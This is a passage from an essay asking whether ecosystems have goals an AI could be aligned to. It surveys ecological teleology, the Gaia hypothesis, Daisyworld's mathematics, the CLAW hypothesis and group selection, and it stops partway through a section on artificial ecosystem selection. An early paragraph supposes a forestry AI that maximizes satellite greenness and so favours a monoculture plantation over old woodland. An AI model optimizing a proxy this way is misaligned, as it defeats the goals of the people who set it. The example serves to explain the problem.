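# Do ecosystems optimize anything that an AI could usefully be aligned to?

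## What would count as an ecosystem having a goal

Ecologists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether a forest, a lake or the living world as a whole has a goal. The question now matters outside biology because some writers propose that advanced AI should serve the natural world, not just human preferences. People disagree about what they value, and nobody has a settled method for turning their disagreements into instructions for a machine. If nature already had a definite goal, such as its own persistence, engineers could give an AI that goal without resolving the dispute over human values. That plan depends on nature having a goal, which can mean several very different things.

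An ecosystem consists of the organisms living in a place and the physical surroundings they exchange matter and energy with. The word comes from the British botanist Tansley, who argued in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (1935) that organisms and their habitat form a single physical system. He granted that scientists draw the boundaries of such systems partly for convenience. The biosphere is all life on Earth together with the parts of air, water and rock that it affects.

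An AI system's objective is the quantity or standard by which its developers train, select or judge its behaviour. Alignment involves both choosing what the system should pursue and making it pursue that. Proposals to borrow a goal from nature concern the choice. A proxy measure is a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Suppose developers score a forestry AI on how green a region looks from a satellite. Greenness is a good enough guide to whether woodland is thriving until a powerful system optimizes for it. Such a system would select a fertilized plantation of one fast-growing species over an old wood, because the plantation looks greener.

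### Settling, regulation, function, interests

Someone who attributes a goal to an ecosystem may mean only that it settles where some quantity is at a maximum or minimum. A ball released in a bowl also does this, coming to rest at the bottom, where its height is least, but nobody thinks the ball has a goal. For any state to which a system reliably returns after small disturbances, a mathematician can construct a function that decreases along every nearby path and reaches its minimum at that state. Saying that the system minimizes something therefore adds almost nothing to saying that it is stable, unless someone names the quantity in advance and many systems minimize that same quantity.

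A thermostat regulates a room's temperature instead of just letting it settle. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms, so the temperature stays near a set value despite open windows and cold nights. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, treated self-regulating machines as model cases of purposive systems. According to *Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023), cybernetic theorists in the 1940s commonly defined purpose by outward behaviour, such as persistence and plasticity (roughly, keeping at an outcome and reaching it by different routes).

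By that standard, much of lifeless nature comes close to having purposes. Krohs and Zimmer (2023), in *Do ecosystems have functions?*, point out that the streams into and out of a lake keep its level nearly constant, and that snowfall and melting do the same for a glacier. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, extend the point to planets: any planet that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat should reach a steady state, inhabited or not. But the lake has no chosen target like the thermostat's twenty degrees. Its level is wherever inflow and outflow balance, and if the outlet erodes a metre deeper, the lake will hold the new level just as steadily.

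Mammals also hold their body temperature steady, but their mechanism exists for yet another reason. They shiver and sweat because ancestors that kept their temperature in a workable range left more descendants than those that did not. The mechanism's effect therefore explains why it exists. This lets biologists call temperature control the function of shivering and say that an animal that no longer shivers in the cold is malfunctioning, while a lake cannot malfunction in this sense.

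The most demanding claim is that the system has interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. Heatstroke is bad for a dog, for example, even if nobody owns the dog or cares about it. Some philosophers extend interests to plants and other organisms without feelings, arguing that these are goal-directed, functionally organized systems. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi discusses the standard objection, the "Problem of Scope", which is that the same reasoning seems to imply that machines have interests too. Krohs and Zimmer deny that the biosphere has interests. They write that the great extinctions were fatal for individuals and populations but only changed the biosphere as a system, and were not bad for it.

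### A forest in Michigan

People easily confuse these claims because the same ecosystem can satisfy the weaker ones and fail the rest. *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (Gleason, 1926) describes what happens after loggers cut a forest of beech and maple in northern Michigan. Light and wind kill most of the plants on the forest floor, and brush fires kill much of what is left. A thicket of fireweed, raspberry and elder then grows. Within a few years, saplings of the original hardwoods grow taller than the thicket, and eventually the forest returns.

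The forest therefore settles, and it arguably also regulates, if shade is the variable. Felling lets in light, which speeds the growth of young trees until they shut the light out again, a negative feedback like the thermostat's. But each sapling grows towards the light because its ancestors did so and produced more seed than their neighbours. The shade it casts is a side effect, generally a harmful one for the plants underneath, and restoring shade is not why the feedback exists. The sequence also doesn't show that logging was bad for the forest, as distinct from the trees, the ferns and the people who liked walking there. In Krohs and Zimmer's view, an ecosystem that loses its integrity has turned into another system, perhaps a less stable one, rather than broken down.

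Gleason added that the hardwoods come back only if seed trees stand near enough, which weakens even the thermostat comparison. If the loggers had cleared every wood within range, the fireweed tangle might have lasted for many years, and ecologists would have classed it as a plant community in its own right. Unlike a mammal's set point, which is inside its body, the Michigan clearing's set point lay partly in the neighboring woods.

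Gleason was arguing against the American ecologist Frederic Clements, who would have seen the same regrowth as something like an organism maturing. In *The Legend of Order and Chaos*, Eliot (2011) describes two claims traditionally attributed to Clements, that vegetation develops as an individual organism does and that its development ends in a particular "climax" vegetation fixed by the climate. Gleason thought a plant community was "merely a coincidence" of species whose seeds had happened to arrive in a place that met their needs. He observed that each mile of forest along the Mississippi floodplain looks just like the next, yet the flora changes almost completely over several hundred miles, with no clear boundary along the way. Tansley took a position in between. He accepted that a mature community is organized enough to be called a "quasi-organism", but noted that the same adult vegetation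 can develop from open water or from dry ground, while no animal or plant can develop from such opposite beginnings. Eliot argues that later writers have made both Clements and Gleason more extreme than they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecology* entry, most writers on the subject now hold that communities have enough structure to count as wholes, though not as superorganisms.

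A more recent paper, Bourrat and Barron's *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026), proposes a rough test for which living things are candidates for having a goal. A thing passes if it could keep itself going and reproduce after someone picked it up and put it down at random in its normal environment. Bacteria pass, as do most animals and plants, and beekeepers routinely move whole hives. A gene or a liver fails because it works only in the right place in a larger body. An ecosystem is hard to test this way because, in Tansley's sense, it includes its own soil and climate, which leaves little environment to move it into. Bourrat and Barron also defend talk of goals as shorthand, even for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood", for example, replaces a long physiological explanation, and "the forest is recovering" may be equally harmless.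 But they warn that people can forget that such phrases only describe things as if they had goals.

### What natural selection can explain

Functions of the kind that mammalian temperature control has come from natural selection, so it helps to know exactly what selection needs. The usual formula is that of the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published it in 1970. In the version that Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, quotes, there are three conditions:

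- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differing success: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble one another in how well they do.

Where all three conditions hold, the more successful types become more common from one generation to the next without anyone directing it. The conditions don't require genes or bodies, so anything that meets them can be a unit of selection, meaning the kind of thing whose differences in success drive the process.

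Ecosystems vary, and some outlast others, but inheritance is harder to establish. Gleason described newly dug ponds in farmland that get their cattails from seeds on the wind and their other plants from the feet and feathers of visiting birds, so it is hard to say which older pond is the parent. Doolittle borrows a phrase from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and calls this having "too many parents", because a community that draws its members from many sources doesn't closely resemble any one of them. The problem is worse for the Gaia hypothesis, which says that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable, since there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. Doolittle thinks biologists can avoid this problem by letting survival count as well as reproduction, but whether that works is one of the main points in dispute.

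Biologists also use selection to sort the effects of a trait. An adaptation is a trait that exists, or is still around, because selection favoured its effect. A by-product is an effect that does not explain why the trait exists. Hermida and Okasha give the example of a bird of paradise's courtship dance, which attracts both mates and predators. Only the effect on mates explains why the bird dances. Another of their examples bears more closely on ecosystems. An earthworm's burrowing aerates the soil, which then supports more microbes and, in turn, a greater diversity of plants. The benefit to the plants is a by-product, because selection favoured burrowing for its effects on the worms, which would go on burrowing even if the plants stopped benefiting.

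By-products can be as large and as beneficial as any adaptation, so a list of the good things that forests or earthworms do is poor evidence that ecosystems aim at them. Unlike an adaptation, a by-product has nothing to protect it. If a type of worm arose that fed better but compacted the soil, selection among worms would favour it, even if this harmed the plants.

A by-product at one level can, however, become an adaptation at a higher one. Hermida and Okasha imagine a set of related species, in some of which individuals move far from their birthplace, perhaps because this avoids inbreeding. As a side effect, those species end up with wide geographical ranges. If wide-ranging species then go extinct less often, selection among species favours a wide range, and the range has a function for the species. Hermida and Okasha contrast this with grey squirrels that drive out red ones because each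 grey squirrel forages better. Competition between individuals explains that whole outcome, and no selection among species has occurred. A critic who shows that a useful property of an ecosystem began as a side effect must therefore also show that selection among ecosystems has not since favoured it, while a defender must show that it has.

The "organisational" approach, which *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* examines, doesn't tie goals to evolutionary history. On this approach, a living system's goal is its own continued existence, and its parts have functions because they help keep the whole going. This looks more promising for ecosystems, since they wouldn't need to descend from earlier ecosystems to have goals. Krohs and Zimmer answer that the approach requires a closed organization, in which the parts and the whole depend on each other for their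 upkeep, and that ecosystems are too loose to qualify. When a predator disappears, for example, the ecosystem rearranges itself and carries on. They allow for borderline cases. Other researchers have described a bromeliad, *Quesnelia arvensis*, and the creatures associated with it as a system that does close in the required way, though it is far smaller than a biosphere.

### What "usefully" requires

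Suppose that ecosystems do have a goal in one of these senses. It could still be useless to anyone building an AI.

The target has to be definite enough for developers to train or judge a system on it. "Whatever the ecosystem tends towards" is not definite enough. Tansley listed the kinds of lasting vegetation that ecologists of his day recognized, which included the climax that suits the climate and also vegetation maintained by a peculiar soil, grazing, repeated fires or regular mowing. Each is in equilibrium with everything that acts on it, including any mowing, so an AI instructed to bring a field into equilibrium could produce an oakwood or a lawn. "Ecosystem health" is no more definite so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think ecosystems can literally be healthy, others treat the phrase as a metaphor like "a healthy economy", and others think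 ecosystems are the wrong sort of thing to be healthy or ill.

Pursuing the target also has to lead to results that people could endorse after seeing them and thinking them over. Stability doesn't guarantee this, since land that goats have grazed down to stubble can stay that way as long as the goats remain.

Lastly, the target has to give an AI guidance that it couldn't get by asking people what they want from nature. People want clean water, timber, fish and flood protection, and many also want wild species to survive even if no one ever sees them. Ecologists call the benefits that people get from ecosystems "ecosystem services". Krohs and Zimmer insist that this concept is about human needs, because processes in an ecosystem count as services only from the user's point of view. An AI that maximizes a list of these services is therefore serving human preferences, which brings back the question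 of whose preferences count.

The four senses of "goal" would help with different parts of this. If all ecosystems maximized one nameable quantity, the target would be definite, though possibly worthless. A true function would supply a standard of success that no human had picked. Interests would give people a reason to care whether the ecosystem met that standard. Without a function or interests to draw on, developers can often make the target definite only by supplying the content themselves. The obvious way to make "restore this ecosystem" precise is to specify a past state and a list of species, but then whoever chooses the past state sets the goal. Conservationists already disagree about which past state that should be and how far back to go.

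## The case that life regulates the planet in its own favour

The Gaia hypothesis, which the British chemist James Lovelock and the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed in the early 1970s, holds that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. It is appealing because, if true, nature would have a goal that no conservationist had to choose. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, argued that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began and has kept conditions suitable ever since.

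Homeostasis means keeping a variable, such as temperature, within a range through feedback that counters disturbances. Lovelock and Margulis claimed both that life does the regulating and that life benefits. They also thought that something had to sense a dangerous trend and act to oppose it, as a thermostat does. A process that merely happened to counter the trend would not be enough.

### The observations behind the claim

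The Earth's air is far from chemical equilibrium, the state it would reach if its gases finished reacting, while the air of Mars and Venus is close to it. Oxygen and methane react in sunlight, and a methane molecule lasts only about seven years by Lovelock and Margulis's figures. The air still holds both gases because plants and microbes keep replacing them. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that there is about 10^29 times as much methane as there would be at equilibrium. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, imagines sealing some of the Earth's air in a container with some surface rock for 10,000 years. Both would change considerably, while Martian air and rock would stay about the same.

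Lovelock and Margulis also pointed to the climate. The sun has brightened by roughly 30% since life began. They estimated that under the fainter early sun, an atmosphere like today's would have given the Earth an average temperature of about −5 °C, and ice would have made it even colder by reflecting sunlight. Yet they interpreted the rocks as evidence of liquid water throughout that time. Life did survive, although glaciers later reached low latitudes more than once.

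Boyle lists two more observations that defenders of Gaia cite. Organisms recycle nitrogen, phosphorus and other essential elements so intensively that the amount in circulation far exceeds the fresh supply from outside. Several negative feedbacks also act on oxygen, greenhouse gases and the nutrients in the sea.

All of this is good evidence that life has transformed the planet, but weaker evidence that life regulates it. Boyle reports an objection by the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell that life need only affect the air to keep it far from equilibrium. Smog over a city is also far from equilibrium and needs constant replacement, but nobody is regulating it. Lovelock and Margulis noted that making methane takes as much as 5% of the energy that photosynthesis captures, and reasoned that life would not use so much energy without an important purpose. They suggested that methane keeps up the level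 of oxygen by carrying hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where it escapes to space. But the microbes that make methane get their own energy by doing so and release the gas as waste, which explains why they make it without any need for a planetary purpose.

The feedbacks on oxygen and carbon dioxide are real, but life's part in them varies. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work by Kasting and Ji, who think oxygen stayed at around a tenth of its present level for most of the Proterozoic, the aeon that ended about 540 million years ago. Life supplied the oxygen, but minerals exposed on land limited its level by reacting with it faster when it rose.

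Carbon dioxide has a similar brake. Rainwater containing the gas slowly dissolves silicate rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and the reaction runs faster in warm weather. This feedback would also operate on a lifeless planet with rain and bare rock, but plants and microbes strengthen it by breaking up rock. In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) cite estimates that this has cut carbon dioxide by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and cooled the planet by 15 to 45 °C. They add that rock-breaking traits most likely evolved because they release phosphorus and other nutrients to the organisms that have them, not because of their effect on the climate.

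The feedback is also slow. Kirchner (2003) reports in *The Gaia Hypothesis* that carbon dioxide had risen by about 35% since pre-industrial times, while uptake by vegetation and soils had grown by only about 2% of the carbon they exchange with the air each year. Adjustments of 3 to 4% in the exchanges between air, land and sea would have prevented the rise. This is strong evidence against tight control over decades, but not against control over a million years.

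### Weak and strong versions

People who argue about Gaia are often arguing about different claims. Kirchner, an Earth scientist and a long-standing critic, has sorted them into five:

- Influential Gaia: life affects the air, water and rock around it.
- Coevolutionary Gaia: life and its surroundings change each other over time.
- Homeostatic Gaia: life's effects on its surroundings mainly stabilize them.
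- Teleological Gaia: life regulates its surroundings for its own benefit.
- Optimizing Gaia: life makes its surroundings as good for itself as they can be.

Nobody disputes the influential version of the Gaia hypothesis, in which life affects its environment, and Kirchner himself accepts that life and climate are tightly coupled. But neither influence nor coevolution is a goal. Regulation first appears in the homeostatic version. The teleological version would give that regulation something like a function, and the optimizing version would specify a quantity that is at its maximum.

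The stronger claims have lost ground even among Gaia's supporters. Lovelock and Watson wrote in 1982 that the biosphere keeps the climate "at an optimum". In 1995 Lovelock wrote that his and Margulis's original hypothesis was wrong, and that self-regulation emerges from living things and the material Earth evolving together. By 2002 the British Earth scientist Timothy Lenton claimed only that the Earth system "self-regulates in a habitable state". A habitable planet needs only the liquid water, tolerable temperatures, energy and nutrients that some kind of life requires, which is far easier to achieve than an optimum. Boyle tries to keep the weaker claim refutable. He defines Gaia as a planet-wide system of chemical disequilibrium that depends on life and promotes habitability, and predicts a similar system wherever life has lasted on another planet.

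### Daisyworld

The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection works on organisms and could not have produced a planet that regulates itself. Lovelock (2003) recalled realizing that they were right but still thinking that "something keeps the Earth habitable". So in 1981 he designed an imaginary planet on which ordinary competition between plants would control the temperature. Watson and Lovelock (1983) published the mathematics in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* and warned readers that they weren't trying to model the Earth.

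Daisyworld is a grey planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and a sun that slowly brightens. Two kinds of daisy grow there, one black and one white. Each covers some fraction *a* of the planet, and that fraction changes according to

da/dt = a(xβ − γ)

where *x* is the fraction of land still bare, β is the daisies' growth rate and γ is their death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. More bare ground means faster spread, and a population holds steady when growth and death balance. The growth rate depends only on the temperature *T* where the daisies stand:

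β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

This curve is a symmetrical hump. Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C, where β is 1, and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C.

The daisies affect the temperature through their albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. White daisies reflect 0.75 of it, bare ground 0.5 and black daisies 0.25. The planet's albedo *A* is the average of these, weighted by area. The planet must radiate as much heat as it absorbs, so its overall temperature *Te* satisfies

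σ(Te + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

where σ is a physical constant, *S* is a fixed amount of sunlight and *L* is the sun's brightness relative to that amount. Finally, dark patches are warmer than pale ones. A daisy with albedo *Ai* has the local temperature

Ti = Te + 20(A − Ai)

so a daisy that reflects 0.25 less than the planet as a whole is 5 °C warmer than the planet as a whole.

Suppose both colours are present and the area each covers is steady. Then xβ must equal γ for each. They compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so they also grow at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5 °C, so daisies at different temperatures can grow equally fast only if one kind is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. The formula for local temperature fixes the gap between them at 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 °C. The white daisies are therefore at 17.5 °C and the black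 ones at 27.5 °C, however bright the sun is.

Those two temperatures are each five degrees from the optimum, so the growth rate at both is 1 − 0.003265 × 25, or 0.918. The bare fraction is 0.3 divided by 0.918, about 0.327, so daisies cover the other 67% of the land. That total also stays the same when the sun's output changes, although the mix of colours shifts.

The planet's overall temperature behaves more oddly. Putting the black daisies' figures into the local formula gives 27.5 = Te + 20(A − 0.25), which rearranges to

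Te = 32.5 − 20A

When the sun brightens, everything warms a little at first. This brings the white daisies closer to 22.5 °C and takes the black ones further from it, so white daisies spread at the expense of black. The planet then reflects more light, *A* rises, and by the last equation *Te* falls, so the planet gets cooler as its sun gets brighter. As the daisies go from nearly all black to nearly all white, *A* rises from about 0.33 to about 0.67 and the planet cools from about 26 °C to about 19 °C. *Daisyworld*, a review by Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) of 25 years of work on the model, reports that both colours survive while *L* goes from 0.75 to 1.38. Over that range a lifeless grey planet would warm from about 6 °C to about 52 °C.

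The regulation eventually fails. Lenton and Lovelock found that daisies last until solar luminosity, *L*, reaches about 1.5, compared with 1.11 for grey daisies that don't affect the temperature. At that point even an all-white population overheats and dies out suddenly. *L* would have to fall to about 1.16 before white daisies could grow again, because the planet is much hotter without them.

The Daisyworld model is a counterexample to the claim that planetary regulation needs foresight. No daisy detects the planet's temperature, and Watson and Lovelock stress that the system contains no physical reference temperature like a thermostat's setting. But because nothing on Daisyworld senses a dangerous trend and acts against it, this defence abandons a requirement that Lovelock had insisted on in 1974.

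Watson and Lovelock also tried a version in which white clouds formed above the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet. Black daisies were still warmer than white ones, which helped them on a cool planet, and they drove the white daisies extinct. The temperature was still steady, but colder than the optimum for their growth. Daisies grow more slowly both above and below the optimum, so whether they warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach a range where having more daisies slows growth, and the system settles there.

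This supports Kirchner's view that there is a conflict at the centre of the hypothesis. Organisms that improve their surroundings for themselves multiply and improve them further, and this positive feedback is destabilizing. The system stabilizes when the organisms' own effects start to hold them back. Lenton and Lovelock think something like this has happened on Earth, with land plants lowering carbon dioxide and temperature until both began to limit plant growth. If they are right, the climate is stable partly because it settled in a state that is poor for plants.

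### Does the model assume its result?

In the original Daisyworld, the daisies that gain from a disturbance always counteract it. Cold favours black daisies, which warm the planet, and heat favours white ones, which cool it. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that is not particularly common in the real world.

According to Boyle, a small change would reverse the outcome if the white daisies grew best at a lower temperature than the black ones. As they spread, they would cool the planet, which would help them spread further and cool it more. Natural selection would favour them at every step. Keeling had already tried the warming equivalent in 1991, as Wood and colleagues recount. He added a plant called kudzu, which was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33 °C. Kudzu outcompeted the black daisies on the warm patches and heated the planet until the white daisies, and eventually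 all life, died out.

Dawkins also worried that "cheats" would skip making pigment and enjoy the climate that other daisies maintained. This objection proved weaker. Lovelock added cheats to the model as grey daisies that grew 5% faster, and they did well only when the temperature was already close to ideal. Once the sun grew too hot, being white helped a daisy more than growing faster did. Each colour benefits the plant that has it, so it isn't a sacrifice for the common good.

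The most damaging test let the daisies adapt. In the original model, the temperature at which they grow best never changes, but real organisms evolve to suit their climate. In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) allowed this optimum to shift towards the prevailing temperature, and the regulation broke down. Wood and colleagues explain that established black daisies adapted to the heat, so white daisies never replaced them and nothing cooled the planet. Robertson and Robinson concluded that organisms may face a trade-off between regulating their environment together and adapting to it.

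Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that real adaptation has physical limits, whereas the revised model let life flourish near absolute zero, which no chemistry would allow. They multiplied the growth rate by a second hump-shaped factor, which shrinks as a daisy's preferred temperature moves away from an ideal fixed by physics and chemistry. This restored regulation in the model. Wood and colleagues add that the earlier failure of regulation is unsurprising, because organisms able to adapt perfectly to anything would have no need to regulate their surroundings.

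Boyle replies that if physical limits were the whole reason the Earth stays habitable, life could never drive itself extinct, and there would be nothing left for Gaia to explain. This doesn't quite defeat Lenton and Lovelock, because in their model the limits only stop the daisies from adapting their way out of trouble, and the daisies' colours still cool and warm the planet. But in Keeling's kudzu model, limits alone weren't enough. Every plant had a fixed range of temperatures it could survive, and they all died anyway. The plants survived in one model and died in the other because the models paired colours with preferred temperatures differently, and natural selection doesn't guarantee the helpful pairing.

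Daisyworld doesn't always regulate its temperature when the daisies' colour and preferred temperature evolve together. In a model by Williams and Noble that Wood and colleagues describe, regulation failed when colour mutated much more slowly than temperature preference. When colour mutated much faster, the planet held steady at one temperature, collapsed as the sun brightened, and then held steady at a higher temperature that suited a new set of daisies. Williams concluded in a thesis that Daisyworld's regulation depends on several key assumptions. By contrast, *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions* (McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that regulates without requiring the traits that help the planet to have a selective advantage. So life can stabilize a planet under more than one set of rules, but the rules determine whether it does and at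 what temperature.

### Plankton and clouds

For a while, ocean plankton seemed to play a role on Earth similar to that of the daisies in Daisyworld. In 1987 Robert Charlson, Lovelock, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren proposed what is now called the CLAW hypothesis, after their initials. Many plankton produce compounds that break down into a gas called dimethyl sulphide, or DMS. In the air, DMS turns into sulphate particles, and water condenses on them to form cloud droplets. With more particles, a cloud has more and smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. If plankton released more DMS in warmer conditions, the clouds would brighten and cool the sea, so the plankton would help regulate its temperature.

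DMS could cool the planet by 10 to 15 °C, according to an estimate that Charlson gave Lenton and Lovelock in 1996 and that they quote. In that estimate, DMS raises the number of cloud-forming particles from 5–10 per cubic centimetre, the level on a lifeless Earth, to about 100. But a large effect on the climate would establish only the influential version of Gaia. To act as a thermostat, DMS would also have to increase when the planet warms and decrease when it cools.

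Ice cores, which preserve traces of past air and dust, suggested the opposite. According to Kirchner, the core from Vostok in Antarctica indicates that DMS made the Earth cooler when it was already cool and warmer when it was warm. Carbon dioxide and methane did the same. Kirchner describes the supposed thermostat as "hooked up backwards". He notes that DMS was the only destabilizing biological feedback he could recall Gaia's advocates proposing, and that they had proposed it by accident.

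Researchers later questioned the other links in the chain. In 2011 the atmospheric chemists Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates argued in *Nature* for retiring the hypothesis. Sea spray and particles from other sources also seed clouds over the ocean, and the number of particles responds much less to DMS than the original proposal required. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the feedback to be weak in its 2013 report and close to zero in its 2021 report. Plankton release sulphur that helps form clouds, but they don't appear to regulate the planet's temperature by doing so.

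## The case that selection never works for the good of the whole

In 1981 Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on Gaia in an essay called "Is Nature Really Motherly?". His objection, which begins with a question about offspring, prompted Lovelock to invent Daisyworld. Doolittle later recalled that the book had "delighted and infuriated" him. After the *New York Review of Books* rejected the essay, Margulis helped him publish it in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, although she disagreed with it.

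Doolittle took Lovelock to mean that natural selection had produced Gaia, just as it produced honeybees that keep their hive at a steady temperature. In the passages that Boyle quotes, Doolittle argued that this would require organisms that help maintain Gaia to be more likely to leave offspring than organisms that don't. Bees meet that condition because a well-cooled hive raises more young and sends out more swarms, and the new colonies inherit the bees' habits. But a microbe that improves the atmosphere improves it for its competitors too. According to Boyle, Lovelock replied by appealing to emergent effects in the climate, and Margulis to neglected sources of variation. Neither explained why microbes that help Gaia would have more descendants.

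In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that selection could produce a self-regulating planet only if there had been many planets with life, most of which had died when their regulation failed. The survivors would also have to seed new planets with life like their own. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected on similar grounds. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) summarises their objection as the lack of a population and of "daughter planets", though he thinks adaptation can happen without either.

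This rests on a principle that biologists associate with the American evolutionary theorist George Williams, whose 1966 book turned most of them against explanations that appeal to the good of the group. Doolittle quotes a later wording: "adaptation at a level requires selection at that level". Williams's own example was a herd of deer that runs fast. If the herd is fast because wolves catch the slow deer, speed is an adaptation of the individual deer, not of the herd. Under this principle, life could still keep a planet habitable, but the effect would be a by-product unless biospheres had competed with one another.

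### A calculation about plankton

Imagine a well-mixed ocean with two types of plankton, producers and cheats. Producers make a gas that benefits all plankton equally, perhaps by brightening the clouds and cooling the water. Making the gas uses energy, so each producer leaves 1% fewer descendants than it otherwise would. Cheats get the same benefit without making the gas.

Let *p* be the producers' share of the population. Let *W* be the number of descendants that a cheat leaves in one generation, including whatever it gains from the gas. A producer gains just as much but pays the cost, so it leaves 0.99*W*. The producers' share in the next generation is therefore

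p′ = 0.99Wp / [0.99Wp + W(1 − p)]

*W* appears in every term, so it cancels. The ratio of producers to cheats shrinks by 1% each generation, whether the gas improves everyone's growth by a hundredth or a hundredfold. Suppose producers start at 99% of the population, or 99 for every cheat. For producers to fall to 1%, the ratio has to shrink by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes about 914 generations. For plankton that divide once a day, this takes about two and a half years.

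The population gets steadily worse off as this happens. Suppose *W* is 1 + *p*, so the gas almost doubles growth when nearly every cell makes it. At the start, a producer leaves 1.97 descendants and a cheat leaves 1.99. After 914 generations, these numbers have fallen by about half, to 1.00 and 1.01, yet at no point could a cheat have left more descendants by becoming a producer.

The calculation assumes that making the gas puts producers at a disadvantage and that everyone shares the benefit equally. If the gas is a waste product, as methane is for the microbes that release it, selection doesn't act against making it. But selection also doesn't preserve the producers if a competitor evolves that can live without producing the waste. And if producers get slightly more of the benefit than cheats do, enough to outweigh the 1% disadvantage, they spread. Daisyworld's daisies are in this position,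 since each one's colour warms or cools its own patch of ground. The calculation therefore leaves open whether organisms can regulate a planet, but it shows that the size of the benefit to life as a whole doesn't affect whether the trait that provides it survives.

### Too many parents

Dawkins's objection about numbers doesn't apply to smaller ecosystems, because there are many ponds and woods. Smaller ecosystems have a different problem, which Doolittle calls having "too many parents". Doolittle took the phrase from Godfrey-Smith, who argued that the parent-offspring relation gets less clear as the number of parents grows, until "there are no parents at all".

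The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this is only a matter of degree. He wrote that a community of *n* organisms may descend from up to *n* older communities, much as a sexual organism descends from two parents. Doolittle replies that the mixing happens at very different speeds. A pea plant's genes trace back to more ancestors with each earlier generation, but at each step the offspring resemble their two parents more than they resemble most other peas. A new pond mixes all its sources in the first generation. If its forty species come from forty different ponds, each older pond has contributed one fortieth of the community, and any advantage that depended on a particular combination of species is probably lost.

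Small partnerships can avoid this problem. Lichens and the complex cells of animals and plants began as associations between separate species. In *Community-level evolutionary processes*, Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski (2022) accept that these associations became new individuals on which selection could act, because the partners passed to the next generation together. But they note that such mergers have involved only a few species.

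Some ecologists think that a larger community could inherit its character through one dominant species, such as a tree. They grow trees of known genetic types together in one plot and record the other species that live on each. They use "community heritability" to mean the share of the variation between these communities that is associated with the trees' genes. Researchers have found such effects of cottonwood genes on insects and other arthropods. Lean and colleagues reply that this shows only that a tree's genes affect which insects settle on it. The insects on a young cottonwood needn't descend from those on its parent. Ordinary selection among trees could explain the pattern, as selection among beavers explains dams. Dawkins's term "extended phenotype" covers such effects of an organism's genes on the world outside its body.

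### Bacteria that poison themselves

If selection favours whatever helps an organism outcompete its neighbours, some populations should destroy their own surroundings. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, observed this in a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus*, which they grew in a liquid containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released organic acids that lowered the pH from neutral to about 4. *Paenibacillus* can't survive at that pH, and after 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells. To check that the acid was responsible, they added a phosphate buffer, which resists changes in acidity. A small amount of buffer slowed the deaths, and a larger amount prevented them.

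Less sugar, or a moderate dose of antibiotic, alcohol or salt, normally harms bacteria, but here it kept the population alive because the bacteria grew more slowly and made less acid. With an intermediate amount of buffer, cultures that started sparse survived, while those that started crowded died out.

To find out how common this is, Ratzke and colleagues picked the 22 strains that changed the acidity of their surroundings most from a set of 119 soil bacteria, and plotted results for 21. Five of these died out with little buffer but grew with plenty. The researchers describe this as around 25% of the strains, which is correct for those tested but is only about 4% of the original 119. Four more strains grew less well in the conditions they created, 11 were largely unaffected, and one did better.

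Ratzke and colleagues suspect that a cell that consumes sugar quickly outgrows a more restrained neighbour, even though this eventually kills them both. That fits the plankton calculation, but they didn't test fast strains against slow ones, so their explanation is a conjecture. A laboratory culture is also simpler than soil, where other species might use up the acid. Still, the cell densities were within the range found in soil, and the liquid resisted changes in acidity slightly better than soil does.

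Some *Burkholderia* bacteria use chemical signals to detect crowding and change their metabolism before they poison themselves. Mutants that can't use the signals die out. Selection can therefore produce organisms that protect their surroundings, perhaps because a bacterium's neighbours are often close relatives that carry the same genes for restraint.

### Breeding ecosystems

People can give ecosystems the clear parentage they usually lack in the wild. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias of Binghamton University published *Artificial ecosystem selection*, which reported an attempt to breed whole communities as farmers breed cattle. Wilson accepted Williams's principle, writing in his grant proposal for the work that adaptation at any level requires natural selection at that level, and he set out to select among whole ecosystems.

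Milius describes the method in *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*. The team added living forest soil to containers of sterilized soil and planted each with a laboratory strain of mustard. They scored each container by the size of its plants. Each line had 15 containers, according to the protocol that Lean and colleagues quote. In one line, the researchers started the next generation with mixed soil from the three containers with the largest plants. In another, they used soil from the three with the smallest plants. They also selected miniature pond ecosystems for acidity.

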